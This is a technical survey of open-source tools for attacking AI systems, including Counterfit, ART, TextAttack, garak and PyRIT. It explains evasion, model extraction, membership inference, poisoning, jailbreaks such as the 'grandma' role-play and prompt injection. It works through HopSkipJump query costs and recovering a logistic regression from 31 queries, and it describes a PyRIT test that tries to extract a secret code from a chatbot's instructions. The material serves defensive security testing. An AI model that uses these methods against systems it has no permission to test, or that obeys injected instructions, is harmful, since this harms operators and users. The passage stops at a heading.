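# Open-source tools for simulating attacks on AI systems in the cloud, on-premises and at the edge

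## What these tools are and what they attack

In May 2021 Microsoft released Counterfit, a free command-line program that attacks machine-learning models automatically and records which attacks succeed. Security teams run such programs against their own AI systems to find weak points before someone else does. Counterfit began as a collection of scripts, each aimed at one model, which Microsoft merged into a general tool for its red team, the staff who play the attacker. *Microsoft Lets Orgs Test Their AI Systems by Attacking Them* (Mackie, 2021) dates the public release to 3 May. In a Microsoft survey, 25 of 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems.

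Microsoft wrote in its announcement that Counterfit can help assess models in "any cloud environment, on-premises, or on the edge", which means in a provider's data centre, on an organisation's own servers, or on a device such as a phone or camera. This claim is about where the target model runs. For running the tool itself, the project page, Microsoft's *Counterfit*, gives instructions only for Linux, Windows with a Linux layer, and one cloud, Microsoft's Azure. The claim is plausible as far as connections go, since a program that only sends inputs and reads answers should work in much the same way wherever the target runs. It is less clear whether the same test tells a security team equally much in all three places, and Microsoft published no results by setting that would help answer this.

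Counterfit runs existing attacks, many of them from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library that IBM started, and TextAttack, a framework for attacking models that process text (Morris, Lifland, Yoo and colleagues, 2020). These three tools mostly attack classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "fraud" and "not fraud". Language models, which write text, needed different attacks, so developers built a second group of tools for them. These include garak, which the chip maker NVIDIA maintains, and PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, which Microsoft released in February 2024 (Microsoft, 2024). Promptfoo and Giskard, also in this group, test applications built on language models.

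### The parts of an AI system

An AI system consists of a model, an application, data and serving software, and a test targets whichever of these parts the testing tool can reach. In a bank's customer-service chatbot, for example, the model is a file of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. The application passes the customer's question and the bank's instructions to the model, and may let the model use tools, for instance to issue a refund. The data include what the model was trained on and any documents it looks up while it works. The serving software loads the weights and answers requests over the network.

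An attacker can target any of these pieces. Most of the tools here test the model or the application by sending inputs and examining outputs, so they can miss flaws in the underlying software. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, a page that tracks the project, lists one such flaw in ART itself, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. It is in the part of ART that works with Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs on clusters of servers. The code loads a weights file without restricting it to plain data, so a rigged file can carry arbitrary Python objects, and loading those can run an attacker's code. In 2021, Microsoft noted that attacks on AI systems also involve traditional exploitation, and it gave Counterfit a way to connect to ordinary hacking tools.

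### Six kinds of attack

IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* sorts the threats to a model into evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference. Jailbreaks and prompt injection became threats with the arrival of language models.

In an evasion attack, someone changes an input so that the model misclassifies it. For example, replacing a few words in a negative film review with near-synonyms can make the model label it as positive. For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$, the attacker wants a changed input $x'$ with $f(x') \neq f(x)$. The difference between $x$ and $x'$ must stay below some limit, because otherwise the attacker could change the label by writing a different review.

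Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or its weights. A competitor could send 50,000 photographs to a paid image-labelling service and train its own model on the labels it gets back. Someone who can read the disk where the weights are stored can copy the file without querying the model.

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Suppose a clinic trains a model on its patients' records. An outsider who already has one person's details submits them to the model, sees that it returns an answer with unusually high confidence, and concludes that this person was probably a patient. IBM Research uses the broader term "inference" for any attack on the privacy of training data.

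Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. Attackers who can feed a mail filter false labels can teach it to treat a rival's messages as spam. Mackie reported that Microsoft, in its guidance for developers at the time of the Counterfit release, called data poisoning the greatest threat to machine-learning systems because it is hard to detect. None of the attacks Microsoft listed for Counterfit poisons training data, because a tool that only sends inputs to a finished model cannot change the data the model learned from. A clean Counterfit scan therefore does not show that a model is free of poisoning.

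In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gets a language model to break its own rules. In one well-known type, which NVIDIA's *garak* includes under the name "grandma", the user asks the model to play a fondly remembered grandmother who talked about forbidden things.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that a language model will read, turning the model against its user or operator. For example, an assistant that summarises e-mail might open a message containing an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and obey it. Tools do not always distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking in the same way. NVIDIA describes one set of garak tests as prompt injection through text encoding, but the disguised request in those tests arrives in the user's own message, which makes it a jailbreak under the definitions used here. Readers of a scan report should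 therefore check which of the two was tested.

### How much the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights and compute gradients, which show how the output would change if any part of the input changed slightly. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, and the kind of output matters a good deal.

A classifier assigns a probability to each category and labels the input with the most probable one. An attacker with access to gradients can learn from one calculation which of a picture's thousands of pixels to change, and in which direction. An attacker with black-box access to scores sees the probabilities, and can make a small change, see "spam" fall from 0.93 to 0.90, keep the change and try another. An attacker with black-box access to labels only would see "spam" both before and after that change, and learns nothing from it until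 the label flips. Label-only attacks still work, but they usually need many more calls to the target, so the query budget, which is the number of calls an attack may make, limits them most.

Language models roughly fit the same scheme. A service that returns only text resembles the label-only case, and one that also returns the probability of each word is closer to the case where the attacker sees scores.

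A security team often has better access to its own model than any outsider would. It can use that access to look for the worst case, or test without it to see what an outsider could do. Both approaches are reasonable, but their results aren't equivalent, so a test report should state which kind of access the attack had.

### Three places where a target can run

People use "cloud", "on-premises" and "edge" loosely. For an attacker, the useful distinctions are who holds the model's weights, who controls the network and who has physical access to the machine.

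| Setting | Who holds the weights | Who controls the network | Who can touch the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | The provider, or a customer who stores them on rented machines | The provider, with some settings left to the customer | The provider's staff |
| Organisation's own servers | The organisation | The organisation | Its staff and contractors |
| Edge deployment | Every device carries a copy | Often the device's user, or nobody if the device works offline | Anyone who has the device |

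A phone app that sends photographs to a model in a data centre counts as a cloud service here, because the model's weights never reach the phone. Some products belong in more than one row. For example, a security camera might run a small model itself and send pictures to a server when that model's confidence is low. The camera would then need two sets of tests.

The tools can easily reach AI systems in the cloud and on-premises. According to NVIDIA's documentation, garak can call a commercial model over the internet, load a downloaded model on the tester's own machine, or connect to a private web address. Microsoft's *PyRIT* lists connections to more than a dozen hosted and local services, and it can also operate a complete application through a web browser. Neither tool's list includes a phone, a camera or a vehicle. To attack one, a tester has to make the device available at a network address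 or write the connection by hand, and the tool then receives only what that connection passes on.

Physical devices pose a further difficulty, which Matilda Rhode, a security researcher at Airbus, hinted at in her endorsement of Counterfit. She wanted to know where attacks in "feature space" carry over to "problem space". Changing the object in front of a camera so that the camera produces particular numbers is much harder than directly changing the numbers that a model receives.

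### Scans, penetration tests and red-team exercises

A scan runs a prepared set of attacks and reports which ones succeeded. It is easy to repeat, and Microsoft recommended running Counterfit scans regularly, using the first results as a baseline for measuring later fixes. In a penetration test, people try to break in within an agreed scope and a fixed amount of time. They use scanners too, but they also investigate the findings and combine weaknesses that look harmless individually. A red-team exercise starts from an adversary's goal, such as reading another customer's records, and lets the team choose how to reach it. It often tests the defenders as well, who may not know that the attack is an exercise.

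Toolmakers use these terms interchangeably. Promptfoo advertises "Red teaming/pentesting/vulnerability scanning for AI", and Giskard's *Evals, Red Teaming and Test Generation for Agentic Systems* uses "red-team" for test cases that software generates from a written description of the target. So when a company says it has red-teamed a product, it could mean six weeks of work by specialists or one command that ran for about an hour.

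Attacks can also be static or adaptive. A static attack stays the same whatever the target answers, while an adaptive one changes in response to the target's answers or defences. Both can be automated. Many of Counterfit's attacks on classifiers are adaptive in the narrow sense that they try a change and use the output to choose the next one. Most of the garak tests on NVIDIA's list send prompts written in advance. One exception, which NVIDIA labels a prototype, uses a second language model that reacts to the target's replies. Microsoft's PyRIT offers both static and adaptive attacks, along with an interface for manual testing, in which a person devises and revises the attacks.

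### Attack success rate

Nearly every result from these tools takes the form of an attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attempts that the evaluator counts as successful}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

The evaluator is the part of the tool that determines whether an attack worked. It may look for a forbidden word or use another language model to judge the answer. Suppose a tester sends ten prompts to a chatbot, once each, and the evaluator flags three of the answers as successful attacks. The attack success rate is then 30%.

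Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the tester might send every prompt ten times, which NVIDIA gives as garak's default. Say one prompt now succeeds all ten times, a second succeeds four times, a third succeeds once, and the other seven always fail. That makes 15 successes in 100 attempts, or 15%. But three of the ten prompts worked at least once, which is still 30%. An attacker who can retry for free cares about the 30%, while an operator who wants to know how often a single hostile message gets through cares about the 15%. A report that gives "the success rate" without the denominator has left out half the measurement. (Results in garak's output also run the other way round: 840/840 means that all 840 answers looked acceptable, so the attack success rate is zero.)

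The numerator is the bigger problem, because it depends on what counts as a successful attack. Morris and colleagues, who developed TextAttack, examined two leading attacks that fool classifiers by swapping synonyms. The altered sentences often no longer meant the same thing, and 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the limits on changes to preserve meaning and grammar, the attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points, even though the models were no safer. The researchers therefore advise against comparing TextAttack's ready-made attacks by success rate, since each has its own limits.

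### The main tools in late 2026

Work on the tools has shifted towards language models. PyRIT reached version 1.0.0 on 24 July 2026 and version 1.1.0 six weeks later, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, and its package page now lists 1.2.1. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo and would keep developing the open-source project. Giskard rewrote its library for agents, meaning language models that act through tools, and has no plans to add the older version's automatic scan for tabular-data models to the new one.

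The tools for classifiers appear less actively maintained, though TextAttack had a new release in August 2026. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* dates ART's latest release, 1.20.1, to July 2025, and that version also has the Kubeflow flaw. OpenTrain AI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* records a code change as late as December 2025, so work on the project had not stopped by then. Counterfit received updates in December 2021, which Microsoft announced in *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021). Its instructions still set up Python 3.8, which Python's maintainers stopped supporting in October 2024. This is awkward for anyone testing a fraud model or a camera, since these older tools are the ones with attacks for tables and images.

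The licences below come mostly from the projects' own pages. Giskard's *Releases* record its licence, Ecosyste.ms lists TextAttack's, and Rubinlake gives PyRIT's.

| Tool | Maker | Kind of target | Licence | State of maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfit | Microsoft | Classifiers for text, images and tables | Open source | Version 1.1.0; ageing requirements |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | IBM at first, now LF AI & Data, part of the Linux Foundation | Models in most machine-learning frameworks | MIT | Version 1.20.1, July 2025; critical flaw reported |
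| TextAttack | QData, a university research group | Text classifiers and translation models | MIT | Version 0.3.11, August 2026; still labelled "alpha" |
| garak | NVIDIA | Language models and chat systems | Apache 2 | Version 0.15.0; NVIDIA describes it as actively updated |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Generative models and complete applications | MIT | Version 1.2.1; frequent releases since July 2026 |
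| promptfoo | Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI | Applications built on language models | MIT | OpenAI has promised to continue it |
| Giskard | Giskard | Agents and language-model applications | Apache 2 | Version 3.0.1, a rewrite; tabular scan only in version 2 |

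## How the tools attack classifiers and other predictive models

Most of Counterfit's attacks come from other projects. Counterfit connects them to the target model and records what happens. Other tools that attack classifiers connect to their targets in much the same way, so this design explains a lot about what any of these tests can detect.

### How Counterfit connects an attack to a model

In Counterfit, the tester first writes a target, a short piece of Python code that wraps the model. The target specifies the type of data (text, images or tables), the shape of an input and the names of the output categories, and includes sample inputs to attack. Its load function runs once to prepare whatever the model needs, for instance by reading a weights file into memory. Its predict function takes an input and returns a score for each category.

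The attacks come as modules. For version 1.1.0, Microsoft lists 19 attacks on text, 13 on tables and 50 on images. Thirty-one of the image attacks are ordinary edits, such as blurring a picture, rotating it or pasting an emoji on it. They test whether the model still gives the same label after changes that any user might make by accident. An attack must suit the type of data. HopSkipJump, the attack in most of Microsoft's examples, works on images and tables but not on film reviews.

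The tester chooses a target and an attack, adjusts the attack's options and types "run". Counterfit then calls the predict function as often as the attack requires, and saves the original and altered inputs. Microsoft modelled the commands on Metasploit, a program that penetration testers already use to run known exploits, and added logging so that a company's data scientists could study the failures. Version 1.1.0 also made Counterfit available as a Python library, so a team can start an attack from a script whenever it retrains a model.

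The program can print "success" after an attack has failed. Microsoft's *Public internal CF updates to public*, the note that came with version 1.1.0, shows HopSkipJump running against a classifier of satellite images. The output includes a message that the attack failed because it could not find a random image to start from, but the last line is "success: Attack completed". "Success" here means only that the program finished. The project's automated test for this attack and target waits for the word "success:", so it would pass on a run like this one. A team that collected only the last line of each run would also record this failed attack as a success.

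### What "environment agnostic" amounts to

Microsoft calls Counterfit "environment agnostic". It tests cloud services, servers and devices in the same way, by passing an input to the predict function and getting numbers back. The tester is responsible for how the function gets those numbers from the target.

Suppose a company wants to attack the same image classifier on a tester's computer, in a cloud service and on a camera. The attack code stays the same in all three cases, but the predict function changes. If the weights file is on the tester's computer, the function can be a single line that passes the image to the model. For a cloud service, it has to encode the image, attach an access key, send the request, wait if it hits a rate limit, and extract the scores from the reply. For a camera, it might copy the image into the camera's memory and read the result over a cable, if the manufacturer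 left a way to do that.

Microsoft's claim is therefore true, but it is more limited than it seems. The tester has to write the code that handles every difference between the settings, and mistakes in that code look like properties of the model. For example, if the function returns a default score when the network times out, the attack treats that score as the model's output. If the real application shrinks and compresses each photograph before classifying it but the wrapper skips this step, the test covers a different system from the one customers use.

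All seven sample targets in version 1.1.0 load a model file from disk. They include a credit-fraud model, two classifiers of handwritten digits and a model that balances a pole on a cart. None calls a remote service or a device, so they don't help much with simulating attacks on models in the cloud or at the edge.

Dreadnode, a security company, makes a similar claim for its newer commercial testing platform, which covers a narrower range of targets. The platform's documentation, *Traditional ML Red Teaming*, explains that a tester moving between Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services changes only the web address and the login details. The target must accept a request over the web and return a label or a list of probabilities, a requirement that Dreadnode's *Traditional-ML Targets on Cloud* calls the "prediction contract". This is the same idea as Counterfit's predict function, except that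 Dreadnode has written the network code and the tester fills in a form. A camera without a web address still doesn't meet the requirement.

### HopSkipJump step by step

HopSkipJump is an evasion attack that needs only labels from the target model. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduced it for attackers with black-box access and a limited query budget. The attack starts with an input that the model misclassifies but that looks nothing like the original. It then moves this input gradually closer to the original while keeping the label wrong.

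Let $x$ be the original input and $f$ the classifier. For any other input $z$, define

$$\phi(z) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } f(z) \neq f(x) \\ -1 & \text{if } f(z) = f(x) \end{cases}$$

An attacker can compute $\phi$ with one call to the target. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label flips, and the attack tries to find the point on it nearest to $x$.

The attacker needs an input with $\phi = +1$ to start from. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes a version that adds random noise to the original until the label changes. HEART (2024), a library that extends ART's version of HopSkipJump, instead draws random images, up to 100 by default, and stops if none gets a different label. The satellite example failed because every random image the program tried got the same label as the original. This failure doesn't show how close the boundary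 is. ART lets the tester supply a starting image, such as a real picture from the other category.

**Searching for the boundary.** The attacker blends the wrong input and the original half and half, and asks for a label. If the label is still wrong, the blend becomes the new starting point. If it is right, the boundary lies between the blend and the wrong input. Each call halves the remaining gap, so ten calls narrow it to about a thousandth. This is bisection, and it leaves the attacker at a point $x_t$ just on the wrong side of the boundary. (It also shows why HopSkipJump doesn't work on text, since there is no word halfway between "dull" and "gripping".)

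**Estimating a direction.** The attacker now wants to know which way the boundary faces. With gradients, one calculation would show this. With labels only, the attacker makes $B$ slightly altered copies of $x_t$, each moved a small distance $\delta$ in a random direction $u_b$, and asks for a label for each:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

The attacker averages the directions after reversing those that restore the correct label. Suppose an input has only two numbers, and the boundary is a vertical line with the wrong label to its right. The attacker tries the directions (0.8, 0.6), (−0.6, 0.8), (−0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). The second and third lean left, so the attacker multiplies them by −1 before averaging. The average is (0.7, −0.1), which points almost straight to the right, into the region where the model is wrong.

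Bisection never lands exactly on the boundary, so usually more copies fall on one side than on the other. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues subtract the average label $\bar{\phi}$ from each term in the version they use:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \left(\phi(x_t + \delta u_b) - \bar{\phi}\right) u_b$$

**Stepping and repeating.** The attacker moves from $x_t$ in the estimated direction. In round $t$, the attacker first tries a step of length $\lVert x_t - x \rVert / \sqrt{t}$, halving it if necessary until the label stays wrong. The new point may be farther from the original $x$ than $x_t$ was, but the straight line from it back to $x$ usually crosses the boundary at a point closer to $x$ than $x_t$ was. The next bisection finds that crossing.

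Chen and colleagues prove that, with exact directions and a smooth boundary, these rounds converge to a point where small moves along the boundary get no closer to the original input. They also prove that the estimated direction approaches the true one as $\delta$ shrinks. Neither result guarantees finding the closest misclassified input, because the search can stop at one that is farther away. The researchers suspect this happens when the search starts from an arbitrary image from the target category.

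They also measured how fast the distance falls, and the table gives the median distances for 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, against one widely used model. The Boundary Attack is an older method that also uses only labels. It tries random moves and discards those that restore the right label, whereas HopSkipJump uses the results of those moves too.

| Calls to the model | Boundary Attack, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, one chosen wrong label |
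|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 10.95 |

Each of these photographs consists of 150,528 numbers. A distance of 9.75 means that a typical number changes by about 6 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and a distance of 0.84 means a change of about half a step, which nobody would notice. An attacker who needs a particular wrong label has to make far more calls. After 20,000 calls, the chosen-label attack was still further from the original photograph than the other attack was after 1,000.

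### The Husky AI example

Embrace The Red's *Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI* documents a complete small-scale attack on a model that decides whether a picture shows a husky. The blogger, Johann, wanted the model to classify a picture of Shadowbunny, a plush toy, as a husky.

Johann's wrapper loaded the weights file and 1,316 sample colour pictures, each 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers. The model returns only a husky score, so the wrapper returned both that score and 1 minus it, to give the attack a score for each of two categories. Without this addition the attack might not have run, since HEART's version stops with an error when a two-category model returns a single output. The model gave the toy a husky score of 0.02. Johann then ran HopSkipJump with the default options: 50 iterations, 100 initial evaluations, a maximum of 1,000 evaluations,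 and 100 attempts at finding a starting image.

The "maximum of 1,000 evaluations" looks like a query budget of 1,000, but it is a limit on each iteration. Chen and colleagues warn about exactly this in the instructions for their own code, which Ecosyste.ms' *HopSkipJumpAttack* reproduces. The number of altered copies grows with the square root of the iteration number. The rule in HEART's code is

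$$B_t = \min\left(100\sqrt{t},\ 1000\right)$$

rounded down to a whole number. The first iteration uses 100 copies, the tenth 316 and the fiftieth 707, so a run of 50 iterations never reaches the limit. Estimating directions therefore costs

$$\sum_{t=1}^{50} 100\sqrt{t} \approx 23{,}900$$

calls to the model. Bisection adds to this. Under the stopping rule in the original paper, a picture of this size needs about 24 calls per bisection, or some 1,200 over the whole run. Counting a few more for choosing the step length, the total comes to roughly 25,000 calls for one picture.

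Johann called the attack fast and easy, but said the toy came out "pretty strongly perturbed". This is a little surprising, because in the ImageNet tests 20,000 calls were enough to make the changes invisible on larger pictures. That result was a median, however, which is a poor guide to any single picture. Husky AI is also a simpler model, and Chen and colleagues found that attacks on simpler tasks often needed larger changes. The random starting image may also have led the search to a poor part of the boundary. Johann sensibly suggested trying other settings, but one picture can't show which of these explanations is right.

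The starting image that HopSkipJump finds already fools the model, and every later call only brings that image closer to the original. Chen and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the distance between the two images is below a stated limit.

### The same attack over a network

The run used a weights file on the same machine as Counterfit. Johann had intended to attack Husky AI's web endpoint, the address ordinary users reach it through, but left that for a later post. The attack's logic would have been the same, but several practical details would have changed.

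The most obvious constraint is time. In 2019, according to Chen and colleagues, Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute. At about 23,900 calls per picture, attacking one picture would take about 13 minutes. Attacking all 1,316 sample pictures would take about 31 million calls and twelve days. The provider might also notice thousands of nearly identical pictures from one customer and block the account.

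Rounding is a less obvious problem. Chen and colleagues set $\delta$ to the current distance divided by the number of values in the picture. For a Husky AI picture at a distance of 10, each altered copy then differs from $x_t$ by about one millionth per value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model in memory accepts differences this small, but an ordinary image file stores only 256 levels per value, so its steps are about 4,000 times as large. If the wrapper saves each copy as an ordinary image before sending it, nearly all of the difference disappears and the labels carry almost no information about the direction. Larger values of $\delta$ avoid this but make the estimate less accurate. A tester who overlooked the rounding could easily conclude that the web service is harder to fool than the model file, when only the image format changed.

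Testers can also reduce the number of calls by using fewer copies. One of Microsoft's automated tests starts with 10 copies instead of 100, which would reduce 50 iterations to about 2,400 calls. With fewer copies, the direction is noisier and the final change is usually larger.

### When the tester has the gradients

Johann had the weights file, so he could have run a white-box attack, but HopSkipJump doesn't use the weights. It didn't even use the values of the two scores from the wrapper, only which one was higher. When he wrote his post, Counterfit offered no simple gradient attacks, and its development seemed to be focused on attacks that don't need the weights.

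Projected gradient descent is the standard gradient attack. It fixes the size of the change in advance and looks for a wrong label within that limit, whereas HopSkipJump fixes the wrong label and looks for the smallest change. Let $L$ be the loss, which measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label $y$. In the common version of the attack, each step moves every value of the input a little in the direction that raises the loss:

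$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left(x_k + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(x_k, y)\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ pulls back any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's manual page for these attacks, *art.attacks.evasion*, gives a default of at most 100 steps, each needing one gradient. The default $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, which lets every value in a picture with values from 0 to 1 move by almost a third of the full range. Anyone would notice this, so a tester who wants invisible changes has to set a lower limit.

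A team testing its own model has good reason to use the weights, since the attack can then need a hundred gradients instead of 24,000 labels. With enough calls, though, an attacker who sees only labels can do nearly as well. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, HopSkipJump took 5,000 to 10,000 calls to produce a chosen wrong label with changes about as small as those made by two gradient attacks. On ImageNet, it matched them after 10,000 to 15,000 calls, but only when it could produce any wrong label while the gradient attacks had to produce a particular one.

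ART runs projected gradient descent only on models that supply gradients, and a predict function that returns only scores doesn't supply them. Microsoft's list for version 1.1.0 includes a form of this attack, but all seven sample targets are described as "closed-box", meaning black-box. To run the attack, a tester has to provide access to the model's gradients, which most web services don't offer.

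### Changing words instead of numbers

*TextAttack* describes the tool of the same name, which builds attacks on text from four interchangeable parts. A goal function checks whether the attack has succeeded, constraints rule out unacceptable changes, a transformation generates new versions of the text, and a search method selects among them. The goal function and constraints together serve as the evaluator. This design let the developers rebuild 16 published attacks from a shared set of parts, and it lets a tester combine the synonyms from one attack with the search method from another.

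A typical word-substitution attack on a film review that a model labels as negative first deletes each word in turn and records how far the "negative" score falls. For a 20-word review, this takes 21 calls to the model, including one for the unchanged review. If deleting "tedious" lowers the score most, the attack tries replacements for that word first, keeps the one that lowers the score furthest, and moves on to the next most important word. With ten possible replacements for each of the five most important words, the whole attack takes about 70 calls. The constraints that reject ungrammatical sentences can run on the tester's own machine without calling the model.

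This attack needs far fewer queries than HopSkipJump, partly because there are few words to change and partly because it uses scores. If the service returned only a label, deleting a single word would seldom change that label, so the attack couldn't rank the words. The number of queries also rises with the length of the text. Dreadnode warns that attacks of this type need a query budget at least as large as the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words into which software divides a text.

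HopSkipJump also runs on tabular data, but an equal blend of two customers' records may describe a customer who can't exist, such as one with 1.5 children. ART accepts a mask that marks which values the attack may change. For a fraud model, the tester might let the attack alter the amount and time of a payment but keep the account's history fixed, since a real fraudster couldn't rewrite it. The tester has to choose these values from knowledge of the business, because ART can't identify them.

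### Copying the model

Model extraction requires one set of queries, which the attacker uses to copy the model. The attacker can then study the copy without querying the original again, whereas an evasion attack starts again for each new input.

Some attacks train a copy of the target model on its answers. Their success is measured by fidelity, which is how often the copy agrees with the original on inputs not used in the queries or training. Counterfit lists two ART attacks of this type, Knockoff Nets and CopycatCNN. Dreadnode has written its own versions of both, using the target's probabilities for Knockoff Nets and only its labels for CopycatCNN, and expects probabilities to give the highest fidelity. Its worked examples set budgets of 600 and 2,000 queries, but these are a vendor's illustrations, and copying a large image model would probably take far more.

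Some simple models give themselves away completely. A logistic regression is a common model that multiplies each input value by a weight and turns the sum into a probability $p$. It satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

A model with 30 input values, the number that Counterfit's sample fraud target takes, has 30 weights $w$ and one constant $b$. If the service returns exact probabilities, an attacker can send 31 well-chosen queries and solve the resulting 31 equations to recover the model. Rounding the probabilities makes the recovery less exact. If the service returns only labels, the attacker has no such equations to solve.

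An attacker with a good copy of the model can also use efficient gradient attacks. The attacker runs projected gradient descent on the copy and sends the resulting inputs to the original, hoping that they fool both. Chen and colleagues point out that this often requires a carefully designed copy or some of the original training data. In edge deployments, an attacker may be able to take the weights file itself instead of building a copy.

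HopSkipJump can also help with membership inference when a service returns only labels, without confidence scores. Records from the training data often lie farther from the decision boundary than other records, and an attacker can use HopSkipJump to measure that distance. Counterfit lists an attack based on this distance, but a careful measurement could take thousands of calls for each record the attacker wants to check.

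| Attack | What the target has to provide | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 25,000 calls per picture with the Husky AI settings |
| Projected gradient descent | Gradients | 100 gradient calculations per input by default in ART |
| Word substitution | Scores | 70 calls for the 20-word review above |
| Extraction by training a copy | Labels, or preferably probabilities | 600 to 2,000 calls in total in Dreadnode's examples |

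### What the tools support in late 2026

Counterfit nominally supports all four attacks in the table, but its public code is old. A March 2025 Ecosyste.ms record dates the last change to 4 October 2023 and shows 24 open issues. Version 1.1.0 had already dropped macOS from the project's automated tests, leaving only Linux. Microsoft released PyRIT, which attacks generative models, four months after the last change to Counterfit. The timing suggests that the company had shifted its attention to generative models, although it may still maintain a private version of Counterfit.

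ART has the broadest coverage for classifiers. It handles images, tables, audio and video, according to LF AI & Data's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.19*, and it includes defences as well as attacks. According to NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*, version 1.20.0 added support for recent versions of YOLO, a family of models that locate objects in pictures. It also removed support for MXNet and the first version of TensorFlow, two older frameworks for building models. A bank or factory with a ten-year-old model may therefore need an older version of ART to test it.

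TextAttack remains the natural choice for text classifiers, and the paper *TextAttack* describes a design that works with any deep-learning framework. A team starting now would do better to use ART and TextAttack directly than to build on Counterfit. It would lose Counterfit's common command line and shared logs, but either way it would have to write much the same predict function, which is most of the work of testing a cloud service or a device.

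## How the tools attack language models and agents

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes. A language model returns text, so the tester has to decide in advance which answers count as failures, and the tool needs a way to recognise them. The tools for language models connect to the target much as Counterfit does, and differ mainly in how they produce attacks and judge the answers.

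### One attempt through garak

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* divides the program into probes, which supply attacks, generators, which connect to the target, and detectors, which examine the answers. A harness runs them in order. (garak also has a part called an "evaluator", but it only turns the detectors' verdicts into pass rates. The detector is the evaluator in the sense used here.)

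The probe family "packagehallucination" is a good example because its requests are harmless. Programmers use packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download by name from a public index. Language models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist. An attacker who notices this can publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for people to install it.

Suppose the probe contains a single prompt, a request for a short program that reads an obscure file format. The generator sends the prompt ten times, and garak writes the answers to a report file as they arrive. The detector checks the package names in each answer against a list of packages that exist. If two answers include an unknown package, garak copies both to a hit log, which collects the successful attacks, and adds the verdicts to the report file. The result would be 8/10, which means an attack success rate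 of 20%.

This detector checks whether a package name is on a list, so it gives the same verdict every time, but that verdict can be wrong. It flags a real package as invented if the package was published after the list was compiled, and it may accept an invented name as real if an attacker has already registered it.

By default, garak runs every probe it has, and each probe specifies its own detectors. A tester can therefore scan a model without choosing any attacks or evaluators, but this makes it easy to overlook what the scan measured. For example, if a network fault or a content filter blanks a target's answers, the scan can produce both passes and failures that have nothing to do with the model, and someone has to read the stored answers to notice. NVIDIA supplies a dummy target that always returns an empty answer, and garak marks it as failing any test that requires a non-empty answer,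 such as a test in which the model should dispute a false claim. A detector that looks for forbidden words would presumably pass the same empty answer.

### One attempt through PyRIT

PyRIT leaves more choices to the tester. For example, a bank may want to know whether its chatbot will reveal confidential instructions. The tester adds a made-up code, BLUE-HERON-42, to the instructions of a test copy. The objective is to make the chatbot reveal the code.

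The tester writes a request or takes one from PyRIT's datasets, which also contain templates of known jailbreaks with a gap for the request. A converter then changes the request, for example by translating it into Welsh. The target component sends it to the chatbot, retrying if the connection fails. A scorer checks the answer, and here searching for the code is enough. The memory component saves the whole exchange. Microsoft designed it to keep both the original and converted requests because some converters give a different result each time, and testers couldn't otherwise reconstruct what the target received.

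Scorers can be fixed rules, conventional classifiers or language models. Microsoft's examples of what they can check are whether the target blocked the prompt and whether the attack achieved its objective. If a chatbot politely discusses its instructions without revealing the code, it has not blocked the prompt, but the attack has still failed. Rubinlake, citing Microsoft's documentation, notes that language-model scorers can handle objectives that no simple rule captures, but produce some false positives.

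Memory can contain harmful answers and leaked data, so Rubinlake recommends keeping it in an isolated environment. Microsoft's *User Guide* describes two storage options, a local SQLite file and a database in Microsoft's cloud. A company that runs its model on its own servers for confidentiality would probably want the local file.

Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* describes ready-made scenarios for routine tests. Each scenario combines attacks, datasets and scorers so that a tester can start it with one command. The scenarios cover subjects such as jailbreaks, leaks and scams, and one reproduces garak's encoding tests. According to Rubinlake, PyRIT 1.0.0 added more techniques from garak, including web injection. It also renamed several components, dropped support for older scripts and changed how memory stores conversations. A team with results from an earlier version has to migrate them before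 comparing them with new ones, so it makes sense to record the version number with every scan.

The tools use different names for similar parts. The promptfoo column follows OpenAI (2026), a developer guide that lists the tool's building blocks.

| Role | garak | PyRIT | promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connects to the target | Generator | Target | Provider |
| Supplies the attack | Probe | Dataset, converter and attack technique | Test data and prompts |
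| Decides whether it worked | Detector | Scorer | Scoring criteria |

### Disguising the request

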